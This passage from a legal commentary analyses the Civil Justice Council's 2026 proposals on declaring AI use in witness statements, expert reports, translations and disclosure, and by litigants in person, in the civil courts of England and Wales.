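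The October scheme puts this risk on the witness, who may know least about the firm's software. CMS quotes the Bar Council as agreeing with a rule "requiring witnesses to sign a declaration", so the switch from lawyer to witness matches one consultee's reported view. However, the phrase may be loose wording, since the CJC had proposed that lawyers sign. None of the coverage attributes the change to the Bar Council.

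The court could still order wasted costs against the solicitor or refer them to the regulator. A judge would have much more reason to do so if the solicitor knew that the software had rewritten the evidence than if they had overlooked a single altered verb.

A solicitor can prevent most of these mistakes by telling the witness which tools the firm used and checking the draft with them against the notes or recording. If the worker discovers the error before trial, he can correct his statement and the declaration. Making the correction is embarrassing, but much less damaging than having the other side's barrister discover the error.

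## Expert reports: declaring AI that shaped the evidence

A witness of fact could not sign the October declaration if AI had influenced the substance of their statement, but an expert in the same position could still give evidence if their report explained what the AI had done. The CJC's working group had already treated experts differently in February, but by October it had changed when experts would have to declare AI use and how much they would have to explain.

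### An expert's duty to the court

Under Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules, experts must help the court on matters within their expertise. This duty overrides any obligation to the party who instructs or pays them. The Academy of Experts (2026), a professional body for expert witnesses, summarises the main requirements in its *Guidance for Expert Witnesses on the use of Artificial Intelligence*. Experts must produce independent evidence, uninfluenced by the pressures of litigation, and consider facts that count against their opinion. They must also say when a question falls outside their expertise, or when they have too little information for a definite opinion.

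Paragraph 3.3 of PD 35 sets out the statement of truth that experts sign. The expert confirms that the report makes clear which facts are within their own knowledge, that those facts are true, and that the opinions in the report are their "true and complete professional opinions".

The rules therefore expect experts to use facts they do not know first-hand. An engineer who never saw a bridge before it collapsed can rely on someone else's measurements and a computer model of the load. PD 35 requires the engineer to give details of the material relied on and to say who carried out any test or measurement, so that the other side can challenge the evidence. A bystander's account of the collapse, by contrast, is useful only because the bystander was there, so an AI tool that improves the account makes it less useful.

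The Civil Justice Council accepted in February that expert evidence "may properly include AI generated material" if the expert properly identifies and explains the use of AI. The opinion still has to be the expert's own. The Academy regards letting AI write an entire report as a clear violation of an expert's duties, even if the expert edits it afterwards.

### The survey and the American case

The group's figures came from a survey that Bond Solon, a company that trains expert witnesses, published on 7 November 2025. Of the 525 experts who contributed, 20% had used AI in that work. According to Kennedys' *AI*, an article by the law firm, most of these experts had used it to help with research. Others had rephrased their writing, checked grammar and spelling, or calculated results from data. Kennedys gives no percentage for each use, so it is unclear how many had used AI for something that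 could change an opinion.

The survey also found that 89% of respondents wanted specific guidance on AI for expert witnesses in the UK. Bond Solon thought the low uptake was probably due to fear of criticism. If so, the same fear may have stopped some respondents from admitting to using AI, so the true figure may have been higher than 20%.

More worryingly, 14% of the experts Bond Solon surveyed said they would accept an instruction if the solicitor insisted on giving them an AI-generated draft of their report. Mr Justice Waksman, a High Court judge, raised this as a concern at Bond Solon's conference the day before the company published the survey. An expert who accepts such a draft starts from an opinion that no expert has formed, supplied by a solicitor who wants their client to win.

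These figures are more than a year old, and AI use has probably grown since. Bond Solon still quoted the 89% figure in the agenda for its November 2026 conference.

The Civil Justice Council's group also relied on *Kohls v Ellison*, a January 2025 federal case in Minnesota, as an example of how failure to disclose AI use could put erroneous evidence before a court. An expert on the dangers of AI and misinformation had used AI to draft his evidence, which cited two academic articles that did not exist. Mosby reports in *Why you must verify AI-generated content in your expert report* that the court excluded the evidence.

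*Kohls* supports checking references more than it supports declaring AI use. A declaration would not have corrected the two false citations, and anyone could have found the errors by looking them up. Declarations are more useful for errors in analysis, because an opponent cannot easily tell whether an AI tool sorted 3,000 medical records correctly, or even that one was used.

The group's other, more persuasive reason was that undisclosed AI use could undermine the "level playing field between experts". Suppose two accountants review 20,000 invoices for opposite sides. One reads a sample of 500, and the other has an AI tool classify all 20,000 but does not mention the tool. The judge may assume that a professional read every invoice and prefer the second report, while the first accountant's side does not know to question the tool's classifications.

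### The February proposal

The group proposed adding a requirement to paragraph 3.3 of PD 35 that experts explain any use of AI, except for transcription and other administrative tasks, and identify the tools. Under the slightly different wording of the Civil Justice Council's consultation question, the statement of truth would confirm that the report identified and explained any such AI, so the explanation itself could go in the body of the report.

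The proposal was broader than the group's own reasoning supported. Just before making it, the group had said it was difficult to see why experts should necessarily disclose using AI "as a research tool or to extract material from voluminous documents". Neither clearly counts as an administrative use, so experts would probably have had to declare both. For example, a surgeon who asked a chatbot for recent papers on knee replacements, and then read them, would have had to name the chatbot even if it had not affected the surgeon's opinion.

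### What the experts' bodies were saying

The Expert Witness Institute asked its members for their views by 5 April. In its notice, Mosby highlighted the proposed change to the statement of truth and asked whether guidance on AI should be a matter for experts' professional bodies, a question the CJC had asked only about lawyers. If so, the Institute wanted to know how experts should deal with inconsistencies between the bodies they belonged to. A surgeon, for example, might belong to a royal college, the Institute and the Academy, and receive different advice on AI from each. The notice shows the Institute's concerns but not its eventual response to the CJC.

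The Academy of Experts published its guidance on 30 January, 18 days before the consultation opened. Kennedys' *AI and the expectations for expert witnesses* notes that Lord Neuberger, a former President of the Supreme Court, wrote the foreword. The guidance is the fullest account of what an experts' body thought its members should do, though it is not a response to the CJC.

The Academy sorts uses of AI by risk. Research, document summaries and grammar checks are usually low-risk. High-risk uses include generating substantive content for the report and carrying out material analysis that the expert will base an opinion on. The same use can move between categories. For example, research becomes riskier if the expert knows nothing about the topic.

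For a high-risk use, the expert should first tell the instructing lawyers and make sure neither they nor the client objects. The expert should also record the specific prompts. For a low-risk use, the expert may not need to tell the lawyers, but should be ready to explain the use under cross-examination. The Academy is less definite about telling the court. It advises experts to check whether any rule requires disclosure and to discuss it with the lawyers, since disclosure may be advisable even when the position is unclear.

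The Academy also expects experts to know how their teams have used AI. This matters for either version of the declaration, because an accountant's report may depend on work by junior staff. If one of them used a chatbot to reconcile the accounts and told nobody, the accountant could honestly sign a declaration that omitted its use.

### The Bar Council's objections

Among the lawyers' bodies, APIL supported declarations by experts, and the Birmingham Law Society saw value in naming the tools. The Bar Council agreed that experts needed more guidance but reported concerns among barristers that mentioning AI in the statement of truth might be counterproductive.

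The Bar Council's main worry was that experts might think disclosing their use of AI was enough, and not independently confirm the data it had gathered or the conclusions it had reached. The statement of truth is meant to make experts confirm their opinions and the material behind them. The Bar Council saw the problem in *Kohls* as the danger that experts would give up their independent judgment, rather than the use of AI in itself.

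It also thought existing rules probably covered most of what was needed, since experts must already disclose the facts and assumptions behind their opinions and any help from others. This is only partly convincing. PD 35 requires experts to say "who" carried out a test or measurement, and many would not think to name software. The survey respondents who wanted specific guidance evidently did not find the existing rules clear enough.

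The objection to the wording was stronger. The February draft covered every field of expertise but did not specify how much detail an expert should give. Some experts would write only that they had used AI in preparing the document, a stock sentence that barristers already sometimes see. Others might refuse to sign because they could not tell whether a feature of their search engine counted as AI. Opponents could waste time in cross-examination on an undeclared use of AI as a dictionary or thesaurus.

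The Bar Council preferred guidance listing common uses of AI that experts should declare, perhaps including preparing chronologies and references and collating facts from large numbers of documents. The guidance could differ between disciplines, and the CJC could decide later whether it needed to go further.

In making this case, the Bar Council pointed out that an opposing expert usually reviews a report, but that a court struggles to verify the details itself, particularly when the parties share a single joint expert. That is also a good argument for a declaration, because parties without a second expert to notice a strange result have even more need to know that AI produced it.

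### The October recommendation

The group kept the declaration but changed almost everything about it. The October column below combines accounts by Legal Futures, Local Government Lawyer and Carolino with remarks made a week later by Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, the group's deputy chair.

| | February 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When an expert must declare AI use | After any use beyond administrative ones | When AI generated or influenced the report's substantive content |
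| What the expert must explain | How they used AI | Enough for opponents and the court to scrutinise and test the evidence |
| Whether to name the tool | Always | Only exceptionally |
| Where the requirement would go | The statement of truth in PD 35 | An amendment to the Civil Procedure Rules, alongside revised guidance for experts |

The surgeon who used a chatbot to find papers would probably no longer have to declare it, provided the surgeon read them and formed an independent view. An opponent could still argue that the chatbot influenced the opinion by choosing the papers. "Influenced" is as vague here as it is for witnesses of fact, but this matters less because an unsure expert can add a paragraph of explanation, whereas an unsure witness may be unable to sign.

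Experts who have to declare AI use would have to explain more than under the February proposals. The stock sentence that worried the Bar Council would not be enough, because nobody could use it to test a report. According to So, Smith said the group envisaged that the declaration might include the methodology and confirmation that AI was appropriate for the purpose. The confirmation would be new, since the February proposals would only have required experts to explain what they had done with AI, not to justify using it.

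So describes the recommendation as covering AI that helped to produce or inform "a significant chunk" of a report. This is probably a loose paraphrase of "substantive content", and it could mislead experts about short passages. For example, a lost-profits figure calculated by AI is substantive even if it takes up one line of a 60-page report, because it may decide the whole claim.

Smith also said that the expert would name the tool "exceptionally although not always". The group had rejected a general duty on lawyers to name their tools, but the case for such a duty is stronger for experts. The Bar Council's argument that others need to know which product was used is strong for a tool that reads medical scans, because one product may miss far more tumours than another. It is weaker for a chatbot that summarised a bundle of letters, since the opponent can read the letters. If the purpose is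 to let others test the evidence, experts in medicine and engineering may need to name their tools fairly often.

Several of these changes address the Bar Council's objections, especially the new standard for detail and the narrower test for when to declare. But none of the accounts of the final report credits the Bar Council, and the Academy had already based its guidance on risk before the consultation began. The group announced its support for "proportionate transparency" in the summer, after reading the responses, but the published accounts do not link this to any of them. Carolino reports two reasons for the October recommendation, transparency and a level playing field. The group had already given the level playing field as a reason in February, so the responses may have changed the form of the declaration but did not supply the basic reason for it.

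The revised guidance could matter as much as the declaration. The Council reports that it would amend the 2014 guidance for the instruction of experts in civil claims. Under PD 35, experts and those who instruct them are expected to have regard to this guidance, and experts already have to state in their reports that they are aware of it. A section on AI would therefore have more force than advice from the Academy or the Institute. It would also give experts from different professions the same text, which would partly address the Institute's worry about inconsistent advice.

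### A valuer's report under both versions

Suppose a buyer sues a surveyor for overvaluing a house, and the surveyor's side instructs a valuer to say what it was worth at the time. The valuer has an AI tool search 400 local sales and shortlist the most similar houses. The tool picks six, which sold for an average of £410,000, and the valuer adopts that figure. The tool omits two other similar houses that sold for £340,000 each. Including them would have lowered the average to £392,500. Real valuers adjust for differences between houses instead of just taking an average, but their result still depends on which sales they start with.

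Under the February proposal, the valuer would have named the tool and explained that it had shortlisted comparable sales, which might have taken only one sentence. The buyer's side would have learned that AI was involved, but not how the tool selected the six houses or that it had excluded two cheaper ones.

Under the October version, the valuer would have to declare the use of AI because the shortlist influenced the valuation. The valuer would probably need to identify the sales records searched and the criteria for similarity, such as distance, date and floor area, so that the buyer's side could test it. The report should also explain what the valuer did to check the rejected sales. The buyer's expert could then apply the same criteria by hand and find the two missing houses.

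Writing that explanation might also improve the report before anyone else sees it. A valuer who had not looked at the rejected sales would have to say so or go back and look. The Academy would probably class using AI to make the shortlist as high-risk, so a valuer who followed its guidance would already have told the solicitors and kept the prompts.

The tool's name would not add much here, because both sides can look up the sales. It would matter more if the tool had produced the £410,000 itself with a formula its supplier kept secret. The buyer's expert could not then repeat the calculation and would need the tool's name to find out how accurate it usually was. That situation would be a good candidate for one of Smith's exceptions.

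If the valuer had instead asked a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar planning term and then confirmed the answer in a textbook, the February draft would probably have required the valuer to declare this and name the chatbot. The October version would probably require neither, because the textbook would have led to the same opinion.

### Disclosure before the rules change

Smith did not want experts to wait for the new rule. She was the keynote speaker at Bond Solon's conference in Westminster, scheduled for 6 November, eight days after the final report (Solicitors Journal, *High Court judge to speak on AI*, 2026). The agenda listed her session as "Latest rules governing the use of AI by experts", although the Civil Procedure Rules had not changed.

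According to So, Smith encouraged experts to start disclosing their AI use immediately. She warned that they could face searching questions in cross-examination if they did not properly indicate uses that "may directly or even indirectly generate or influence" their evidence. The words "even indirectly" go further than the reported recommendation. An expert who followed them literally might declare the chatbot's list of papers after all. Many cautious experts will probably do so, because making an unnecessary disclosure is much less embarrassing than having the other side's barrister discover an omission.

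Smith said that AI had not changed experts' duties of independence, objectivity, transparency and competence. She saw the main risk as "the erosion of independent judgment", with experts outsourcing their opinions to an AI agent. The Bar Council had said something similar about *Kohls*. A declaration can only partly prevent such outsourcing, since an expert can describe an AI tool's method accurately and still have accepted its answer without thinking. Cross-examination is a better test, because experts who did not do the reasoning will usually struggle to defend it.

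According to So, an independent social worker in the 2026 family case *Cornwall Council v M* used Microsoft Copilot in producing a parenting assessment, assessments of relatives who might care for the children, and a further report. The judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the expert's report and could not give the evidence considerable weight. The CJC's recommendations do not cover family courts, but a civil judge could treat an expert's report in the same way.

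Smith also advised experts to check, when they receive instructions, whether intellectual property, data protection and regulatory rules allow them to use AI at all. They should tell their solicitor how they intend to use it, even if the instructions do not mention AI. The solicitor can then object before the expert has spent weeks on analysis that may be difficult to defend.

The valuer in the example could avoid most of the risk by following this advice. Suppose the report does not mention AI, and the buyer's barrister asks at trial how the valuer found the six houses. The valuer then has to reveal the AI tool in the witness box and explain the two missing sales without preparation. Even if there was a good reason to exclude them, the judge may wonder what else the valuer left out.

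Smith's warning has less force when nobody will cross-examine the expert. Courts often decide smaller claims on written reports, sometimes from a single joint expert. The parties can put written questions to the expert, but they may not think to ask about AI if the report does not mention it. Until the Civil Procedure Rule Committee acts, an expert in one of these cases could rely heavily on AI without either side finding out.

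## Translated statements and the disclosure of documents

AI can also translate a witness's statement or search a party's files for documents that the other side is entitled to see. A lawyer relying on the result often cannot check it just by reading it, because they do not know the language or have no time to read half a million emails.

### The translator's certificate

A party that files a witness statement in a foreign language must provide a translation. Paragraph 23.2 of PD 32 (which the interim report miscites as PD 23) requires the translator to sign the original statement and certify that the translation is accurate, so a named person is responsible to the court for the English text.

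The Civil Justice Council first asked whether the rules should deal with AI use by human translators, who might correct a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch. It asked whether there was "any need to enquire further" if the translator was prepared to certify the result.

It also suggested a bigger change, letting parties use publicly available machine translation directly. The party would have to name the tool, and opponents would be entitled to check the translation with such a tool themselves. The group did not want to discourage people without lawyers from using AI appropriately when they might have no access to paid translators. It also considered allowing only legal representatives to use machine translation, again with the tool named, but said this "seems unduly restrictive".

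The proposed check could show that nobody had tampered with a machine translation, but not that the translation was right. Suppose a Spanish-speaking witness writes of a business partner, "Me dijo que lo había firmado." This can mean "He told me that he had signed it" or "He told me that I had signed it", and a contract claim may depend on which. If the tool gives the first meaning, an opponent who runs the sentence through the same tool will probably get the same answer, whether or not the witness meant that. A human translator can notice the ambiguity and ask the witness.

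### What consultees said about translation

The Bar Council and the Birmingham Law Society agreed that a certificate from a human translator was more important than how the translator had worked. The Bar Council saw no reason for a rule about translators' use of AI, and the Society saw limited practical benefit in such a rule if a qualified translator was willing to certify that the translation was accurate.

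They disagreed more about machine translations that no translator has checked. The Bar Council opposed changing the rule without a proper technical analysis of the tools' reliability. It wanted to know whether reliability varied by tool, language and subject, whether the tools could handle nuance, and what the risk of bias was. It pointed out that a court can assess a human translator's qualifications, and thought a similar process could be available for AI translators.

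The Birmingham Law Society was more willing to experiment, because the cost and delay of translation can be barriers for some court users. It wanted a translator or another "appropriately responsible person" to remain accountable for accuracy. But it would not object to parties using public tools directly if they named the tool and the opponent could test the translation where appropriate.

Neither the Bar Council nor the Society wanted to limit the use of machine translation to lawyers. The Bar Council said that a lawyer who does not speak the language is no better at judging a translation than a litigant in person. The Society added that the limit might exclude translators, who are often better placed than lawyers to assess accuracy.

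### The final position on translation

The press accounts of the final report by Legal Futures, Local Government Lawyer and Carolino do not mention translation, so they do not establish which option the group chose. The group reportedly opposed declarations from anyone except witnesses of fact and experts, and a general duty on lawyers to name their tools. These positions fit poorly with a scheme that depends on naming the translation tool, but they do not rule out a narrow exception.

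The responses would fit a compromise in which AI may produce the translation, but a qualified human translator has to vouch for it and the party attaches the original. This would be close to the present rule, perhaps with a clearer requirement that the translator be qualified. It would reduce costs less than the February proposal would, because the translator would save time on drafting but still have to compare the texts sentence by sentence. A machine translation can read well and still be wrong.

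The saving matters most where translators are scarce. Thomson Reuters' *Navigating language translation* describes a critical shortage of qualified translators and interpreters in American courts, particularly for less common language pairs and in rural areas. If the same is true in England and Wales, a party with a witness who speaks a rare language may wait weeks for a certificate. Machine translation also tends to be weakest in languages with little text for it to learn from, so the translations that most need a human check would also be the hardest to get checked.

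Attaching the original takes almost no effort and makes the check more useful, because an opponent who doubts a passage can show it to someone who reads the language. In the Spanish example, that person would see the ambiguity at once, and the opposing barrister could ask the witness who signed the contract.

AI translation may also affect whether a witness can truthfully declare that AI did not influence the substance of the statement. If the witness wrote and signed the Spanish text without AI, an accurate AI translation should not make that declaration false. This is less certain when a solicitor interviews the witness through an AI interpreter and drafts the statement in English, because there is no original in the witness's words.

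### Disclosure and machine-assisted review

To prepare its disclosure list, a party must search for relevant documents, including any that damage its case. The extent of this search depends on the court's order and on what is reasonable and proportionate. The party must then let the other side inspect the documents, except those it may keep confidential.

Part 31 of the Civil Procedure Rules sets the general rules on disclosure. The Business and Property Courts use PD 57AD instead, which began as a pilot on 1 January 2019 and became permanent on 1 October 2022, according to Wiggin's *Disclosure in the Business and Property Courts*. Parties in these courts complete a Disclosure Review Document, a form in which they try to agree the issues and the method of searching. Section 2 of the form covers whose files they will search, where the files are, the date range and any plans to use AI.

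The courts accepted machine help with disclosure long before chatbots. The Civil Justice Council traces the change to *Pyrrho Investments v MWB* (2016), in which Master Matthews, a judge who deals with procedural matters in the High Court, approved technology-assisted review. In this method, a lawyer who knows the case usually marks a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software learns from those decisions and sorts the rest. Lawyers then test the results and correct the software until the error rate is acceptable.

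A common check, called an elusion test, is to look for relevant documents among those the software rejected. Suppose a company has 500,000 emails and the software selects 50,000, of which lawyers judge 20,000 relevant. They then read a random sample of 1,500 from the 450,000 rejected emails and find 15 relevant ones, or 1%. This suggests that the software missed about 4,500 relevant emails and found roughly 82% of the total. A team of junior lawyers would also miss some when tired. Whether 82% is good enough depends on the value of the claim, the cost of searching further and whether the missed emails are likely to matter.

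### The February view on disclosure

The group thought that the main issues from *Pyrrho*, the scope and quality of the search, had not changed, but it saw new problems with tools that work from detailed written prompts. In a dispute about a late building project, a lawyer might prompt the tool to find "documents about delay to the roof". The tool could miss an email that says only "still no slates". A better prompt would find that email, so the opponent has a reason to ask which prompt the lawyer used.

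The Civil Justice Council asked how much a party should have to reveal, but did not answer. Disclosure could include the prompts, how the party tested and refined them, and perhaps the sample documents it tested them on. The question is difficult because a good prompt may set out what the lawyers consider the weak points in their client's case, which they would not normally tell the other side.

The group also observed that people would do much less of the checking. They are still needed to test and validate the system, but a party can do the final exercise without them. In the example of the 500,000 emails, the company could hand over the 50,000 the AI selected without a lawyer reading them all. That would save a lot of money, but the company might not notice that they included a confidential letter from its solicitor.

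Despite these worries, the group did not press for a section on AI in disclosure lists, because anecdotal evidence suggested that parties were cooperating. It knew of no dispute over AI in disclosure that had required a court to intervene.

However, judges were already giving directions on the subject. In *Henshaw J talk to Leeds Business & Property Courts Forum*, Henshaw (2026), a High Court judge, described a recent hearing at which he advised the parties to use AI rather than word searches for certain important categories of documents. The parties had agreed to do this in an earlier phase of the case. Henshaw did not say whether they disagreed this time, so his account does not contradict the group.

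### What consultees said about disclosure

The Birmingham Law Society agreed with the group. It thought the label on the tool mattered less than whether the process was proportionate, reliable and "transparent where necessary". It also thought judges could generally deal with problems through their existing case management powers, though more detailed guidance might be justified if disputes arose over prompts, sampling or validation.

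The Bar Council said that larger datasets and innovative ways of handling them made litigation over particular tools likely, so there was "a case for addressing the use of AI in disclosure lists/statements". It expected barristers in different fields to disagree, and suggested that a separate process might be the best way to settle the question.

This was a more favourable view of declarations than the Bar Council took for pleadings and skeleton arguments. The difference is justified, because an opponent can look up a cited case but not an email that the search missed. Often the opponent can judge the quality of the search only by knowing how it was done.

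A section in the disclosure list would still come rather late, because the opponent would read it only after the search was finished, when fixing a poor prompt may mean paying for the work again. The parties would do better to discuss the method before the search, as section 2 of the Disclosure Review Document already encourages them to do in the Business and Property Courts.

### Guidance that depends on another group

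According to Legal Futures, the final report makes guidance on AI in disclosure depend on the working group revising PD 57AD, a condition Carolino does not mention. Disclosure lists would apparently need no statement about AI, since the CJC's group opposed any further declarations.

That part of the outcome is unchanged from February. The interim report said only that guidance might be required "in due course", so including it in a practice direction is a firmer plan. Waiting for the other working group matches the Bar Council's suggestion of a separate process, but none of the coverage credits the Bar Council, and the other review was well under way before the consultation opened.

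The President of the King's Bench Division, a senior High Court judge, convened the disclosure group in the summer of 2024, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Disclosure Review Working Group considering simplification of Practice Direction 57AD*. The group's task includes finding out how AI affects disclosure. An expanded group of judges, barristers and solicitors now has to propose changes. Its published membership includes no one from the CJC's AI group.

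### The review of PD 57AD

The latest published results come from a survey of 215 lawyers, judges, firms and disclosure providers, run from November 2025 to February 2026. The Disclosure Review Working Group's *Review of Disclosure in the Business and Property Courts* (2026), an update from July, reports that 19% thought the reforms now in PD 57AD had been a success, while 64% disagreed. Two-thirds said disclosure now took up a larger share of the cost of a case. In 20 examples, the cost per disclosed document ranged from £4 to £333.

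These costs explain much of the interest in AI. Some respondents thought that AI might be more accurate or cheaper than large teams of human reviewers in some circumstances. Others worried about the tools' reliability, transparency, availability and cost, and about the courts' attitude to them. They wanted clearer guidance on acceptable uses, validation and how parties should explain their approach.

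Only 33% wanted to make technology-assisted review (TAR) or AI compulsory above a certain volume of data. In March, however, Henshaw listed compulsory use above agreed thresholds among the changes that respondents "in general" would support. The July figure is better evidence, because Henshaw called his summary unofficial and said he had prepared it with the help of AI. The figure also casts some doubt on another item in his list, general support for "upfront TAR/AI declarations". The July update mentions only "appropriate transparency", which could mean much less than a declaration in every case.

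Respondents to this survey chose to take part, and Henshaw warned that such people may hold stronger and more negative views than most court users. He also reported that smaller firms struggle to use technology-assisted review economically because they have to buy time on a platform. A rule requiring elaborate testing could make this worse. A firm with 8,000 emails to search may find it cheaper to read them manually.

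The reform ideas in the July update cover most of the questions that the CJC's group left open in February. They include rules on prompts and validation, a revised section 2 of the Disclosure Review Document, clarification of whether technology-assisted review includes AI, and a best practice guide that could become part of PD 57AD. These are themes from the survey, not recommendations. The Disclosure Review Working Group has, however, ruled out simply returning to Part 31, and it hoped to consult on proposals in late 2026 or early 2027.

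After that consultation, the group has to finalise its recommendations and take them to the Civil Procedure Rule Committee. It would be more sensible for the committee to issue the rest of the AI practice direction first and add disclosure later than to hold everything back until then, since the rules on witnesses and experts need not wait for a decision about search prompts.

The CJC wants a practice direction for civil cases generally, but guidance built around the Disclosure Review Document would not transfer easily to an injury claim under Part 31, where the parties do not use that form. A hospital that searches ten years of emails with AI has much the same problem with prompts as a bank does, and the committee may have to write separate guidance for such claims.

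## People without lawyers: from outside the review to an urgent recommendation

The CJC's working group could leave lawyers' own drafting largely alone because lawyers have professional duties and regulators who enforce them. Litigants in person have neither, but their use of AI was outside the group's terms of reference, and the group did not examine it in its interim report of February 2026. In October the group nevertheless recommended urgent work on the subject.

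### Why the group left them out

In the interim report, the Civil Justice Council accepted that people without lawyers would inevitably use AI to write court documents, and it expected many to do so without understanding the risks and without intending to mislead anyone. It called regulating this use "a particularly difficult challenge" for two reasons. AI could improve access to justice, so discouraging people from using it was undesirable, and no framework existed for regulating how litigants in person behave.

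The group also took a different view of invented cases when the person citing them was not a lawyer. Litigants in person must not knowingly mislead the court, but even the most scrupulous can get the law wrong, as they did before chatbots existed. Judges know they cannot rely on these litigants' legal submissions as they would on a lawyer's.

The group did raise the possibility of requiring litigants in person to declare their use of AI. A declaration "would at least alert the court" that the material might be inaccurate or fictitious. But the group recognised that litigants might ignore the requirement, and expressed "no concluded view".

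The alert would probably be less useful than it sounds, because a judge who already treats a litigant's legal argument with caution learns little from being told that a chatbot helped, especially if most litigants use one. A certificate that every citation is accurate, like the one in the Pennsylvania order, would be more useful, because litigants would at least know what to check before filing. But it would be harder to enforce against litigants in person than against lawyers, whom the court can refer to a professional body.

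### What judges can already ask

The judiciary told judges in its October 2025 guidance, which the Civil Justice Council quoted, that chatbots may be the only advice or help some litigants receive. Litigants rarely have the skills to verify legal information from a chatbot, and may not know that chatbots make mistakes. If a litigant seems to have used a chatbot to help with a document, the judge may ask about this and what checks for accuracy were made, and should tell the litigant that they are responsible for what they put before the court.

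Suppose a tenant sues for the return of a £1,200 deposit and cites a case the judge has never heard of. The judge asks where it came from, and the tenant says that a chatbot suggested it and nobody looked it up. The judge can then ignore the case and decide the claim on the tenancy agreement, without anyone having to accuse the tenant of anything. If the claim is otherwise sound, it does not fail because of the citation.

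The weakness of this approach is that it may come too late. By the hearing, the landlord may already have paid a solicitor to look for the case, and the tenant may learn only then that they were responsible for checking it. Guidance for judges does not prevent this, since few litigants in person are likely to read it.

### What consultees said without being asked

None of the 19 consultation questions was about litigants in person. At least three organisations discussed them anyway.

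The Association of Costs Lawyers wanted both lawyers and litigants in person to declare AI use on every court document. It said it had "significant concerns" about litigants in person using AI and asked the CJC to address the gap in regulation. It feared these litigants would unintentionally give highly sensitive personal information to language models. It also feared they would file documents that were "entirely inaccurate or hallucinated", wasting court time and running up costs.

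The Association's case is stronger for litigants in person than for lawyers, because litigants have no regulator or professional code. A declaration is also less effective for litigants, who may not understand what they are signing and don't risk a legal career by signing a false one, as a solicitor does.

The Birmingham Law Society put more weight on the benefits. It supported the CJC's decision to start with lawyers but encouraged it to consider litigants in person "in due course", as a matter of access to justice as well as regulation. It said that AI tools might increasingly be the first or only help some court users get, and that any future approach should address inaccuracy and misunderstanding without discouraging "helpful and legitimate use".

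According to Carey, the Law Society called for "urgent" guidance from the Solicitors Regulation Authority and HM Courts and Tribunals Service, which runs the courts, to clarify what everyone involved in a case, including litigants in person, may do with AI. New Law Journal reports that the Society wanted the courts service's guidance to be "simple and accessible". That guidance matters more for litigants in person, because the Solicitors Regulation Authority has no power over them and few would think to look at its website.

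All three organisations represent lawyers. The coverage does not mention a response from an advice charity or another body that helps people who cannot afford representation. Lawyers usually meet litigants in person as opponents, so they see the harm from a bad document more easily than the benefit to someone who would otherwise have given up. The CJC would need to hear from the advice sector before settling on any rule.

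### The urgent recommendation

The first sign of a change came in July, when the legal press covered a CJC update on the consultation in which the group recognised that litigants in person posed "distinct and evolving challenges". Legal Futures says that the topic was outside the terms of reference, but that the responses "called for guidance anyway", so the final report recommended that the CJC and the Civil Procedure Rule Committee consider it "as a matter of urgency".

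The word "so" makes this the clearest link between the responses and a recommendation, but it is a journalist's paraphrase and does not show how many respondents asked for guidance, how strongly, or what they wanted it to contain. The responses were probably not the only influence. The group had suggested in February that the CJC might want a further report on litigants in person, and by the autumn its chair, Sir Colin Birss, was speaking publicly about the problems such litigants were causing judges. The responses seem to have turned an optional later project into an urgent one. The urgency matches the Law Society's request better than the Birmingham Law Society's, but the coverage does not attribute it to either.

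The recommendation leaves nearly everything else open. Local Government Lawyer describes it as a recommendation to consider urgently whether to introduce guidance. In Carolino's account, the CJC should urgently address the whole approach to AI use by litigants in person, which could include rules. The CJC could therefore still choose the declaration it raised in February, or decide that a page of advice is enough. None of the three accounts gives a deadline.

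Where the guidance appears will matter. The Rule Committee could add it to the new practice direction, but someone who is suing a builder for the first time and has never heard of practice directions is unlikely to see it there. They are more likely to read the notes on the claim form or the page where they pay the court fee. A short warning there to look up every case before citing it, and to keep private papers out of public chatbots, would reach them before they made either mistake. The reported recommendation does not mention the courts service, which could publish this warning.

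### Whether the witness's declaration would bind them

Many litigants in person give evidence in their own cases. The February proposal would not have required a declaration for statements they wrote alone. The consultation questions, reprinted in the Birmingham Law Society's response, limited the proposal to trial statements prepared "with the involvement of a legal representative".

In October the group moved responsibility for the declaration to the witness of fact, which includes a party who gives evidence of what they saw or did. None of the three accounts mentions an exception for people without lawyers, so the reported wording would cover litigants in person and any relatives or neighbours who give statements for them.

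The terms of reference covered only lawyers and experts, which is a reason to doubt that the new duty applies to people without lawyers. It would be odd for the group to impose a duty on people whose position it had not examined, in the same report where it asks someone else to examine it. The wording of the duty is probably a better guide than the terms of reference, but the Rule Committee should say expressly whether these people are covered when it drafts the practice direction.

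If the declaration does apply, it will sometimes treat litigants in person more strictly than lawyers. Suppose a company and an opponent without a lawyer both apply for more time, each with a statement containing an AI summary of six months of letters. The company's solicitor signs its statement, so the exemption for lawyers' own statements applies. No exemption covers the opponent, who may be unable to sign the declaration truthfully. The exemption makes sense for solicitors, who answer to a regulator, but the difference in treatment is hard to defend when nobody disputes what the letters said. The Rule Committee could avoid it by exempting undisputed background in anyone's statement.

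The declaration is less of a burden than it might seem for evidence about disputed events, because people do not need legal training to write "the water came through the ceiling on Tuesday night and ruined the sofa". A judge would rather have that sentence than a chatbot's rewrite of it. The declaration would be much harder on people who struggle to write in English, or to write at all, and who depend on AI for more than spelling.

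None of this affects a litigant's claim form, defence or written argument. The group has not proposed a declaration for those documents, although invented law is most likely to appear in them.

### What judges are seeing

Birss described the problem and the benefits to a conference of legal regulators in London around the start of October. Rose (2026), in *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case*, reported Birss's view that a real lawyer is far better than a chatbot, but that many people using chatbots "would never see a real lawyer". For them, AI was better than what they had before. Judges often found that these litigants explained their cases more clearly and made more relevant points than they would have alone.

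That also helps the court, because a judge who can tell from the first page that a claim is about a faulty boiler does not have to spend the first half-hour of the hearing finding out.

Paid tools can also be cheap for litigation. Rose (2026) reported on 20 November, in *Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool*, that a High Court judge had allowed litigants in person who won their case to recover the £1,488 they had spent on a subscription. A solicitor might charge that much for a day's work or less. The decision suggests that judges can regard AI research as a legitimate litigation expense, which would be hard to reconcile with any rule that treated its use as suspect.

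The burden falls on judges and opponents. In September, a litigant in person filed a 300-page skeleton argument. Before AI, the effort of writing that much discouraged such long filings. At two minutes a page, reading it once would take ten hours. If the other side's solicitor charged £250 an hour, that would cost £2,500 before looking up any cases, and a client who won might never recover the money from an opponent with no savings.

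Birss also raised less obvious problems, including confidentiality, legal privilege and the possibility that AI could mask a litigant's lack of mental capacity. A person who cannot understand the proceedings needs somebody else to conduct the case for them, and confused letters can alert the court to this. If a chatbot turns those letters into orderly paragraphs, the judge may not notice the problem until the hearing, or at all.

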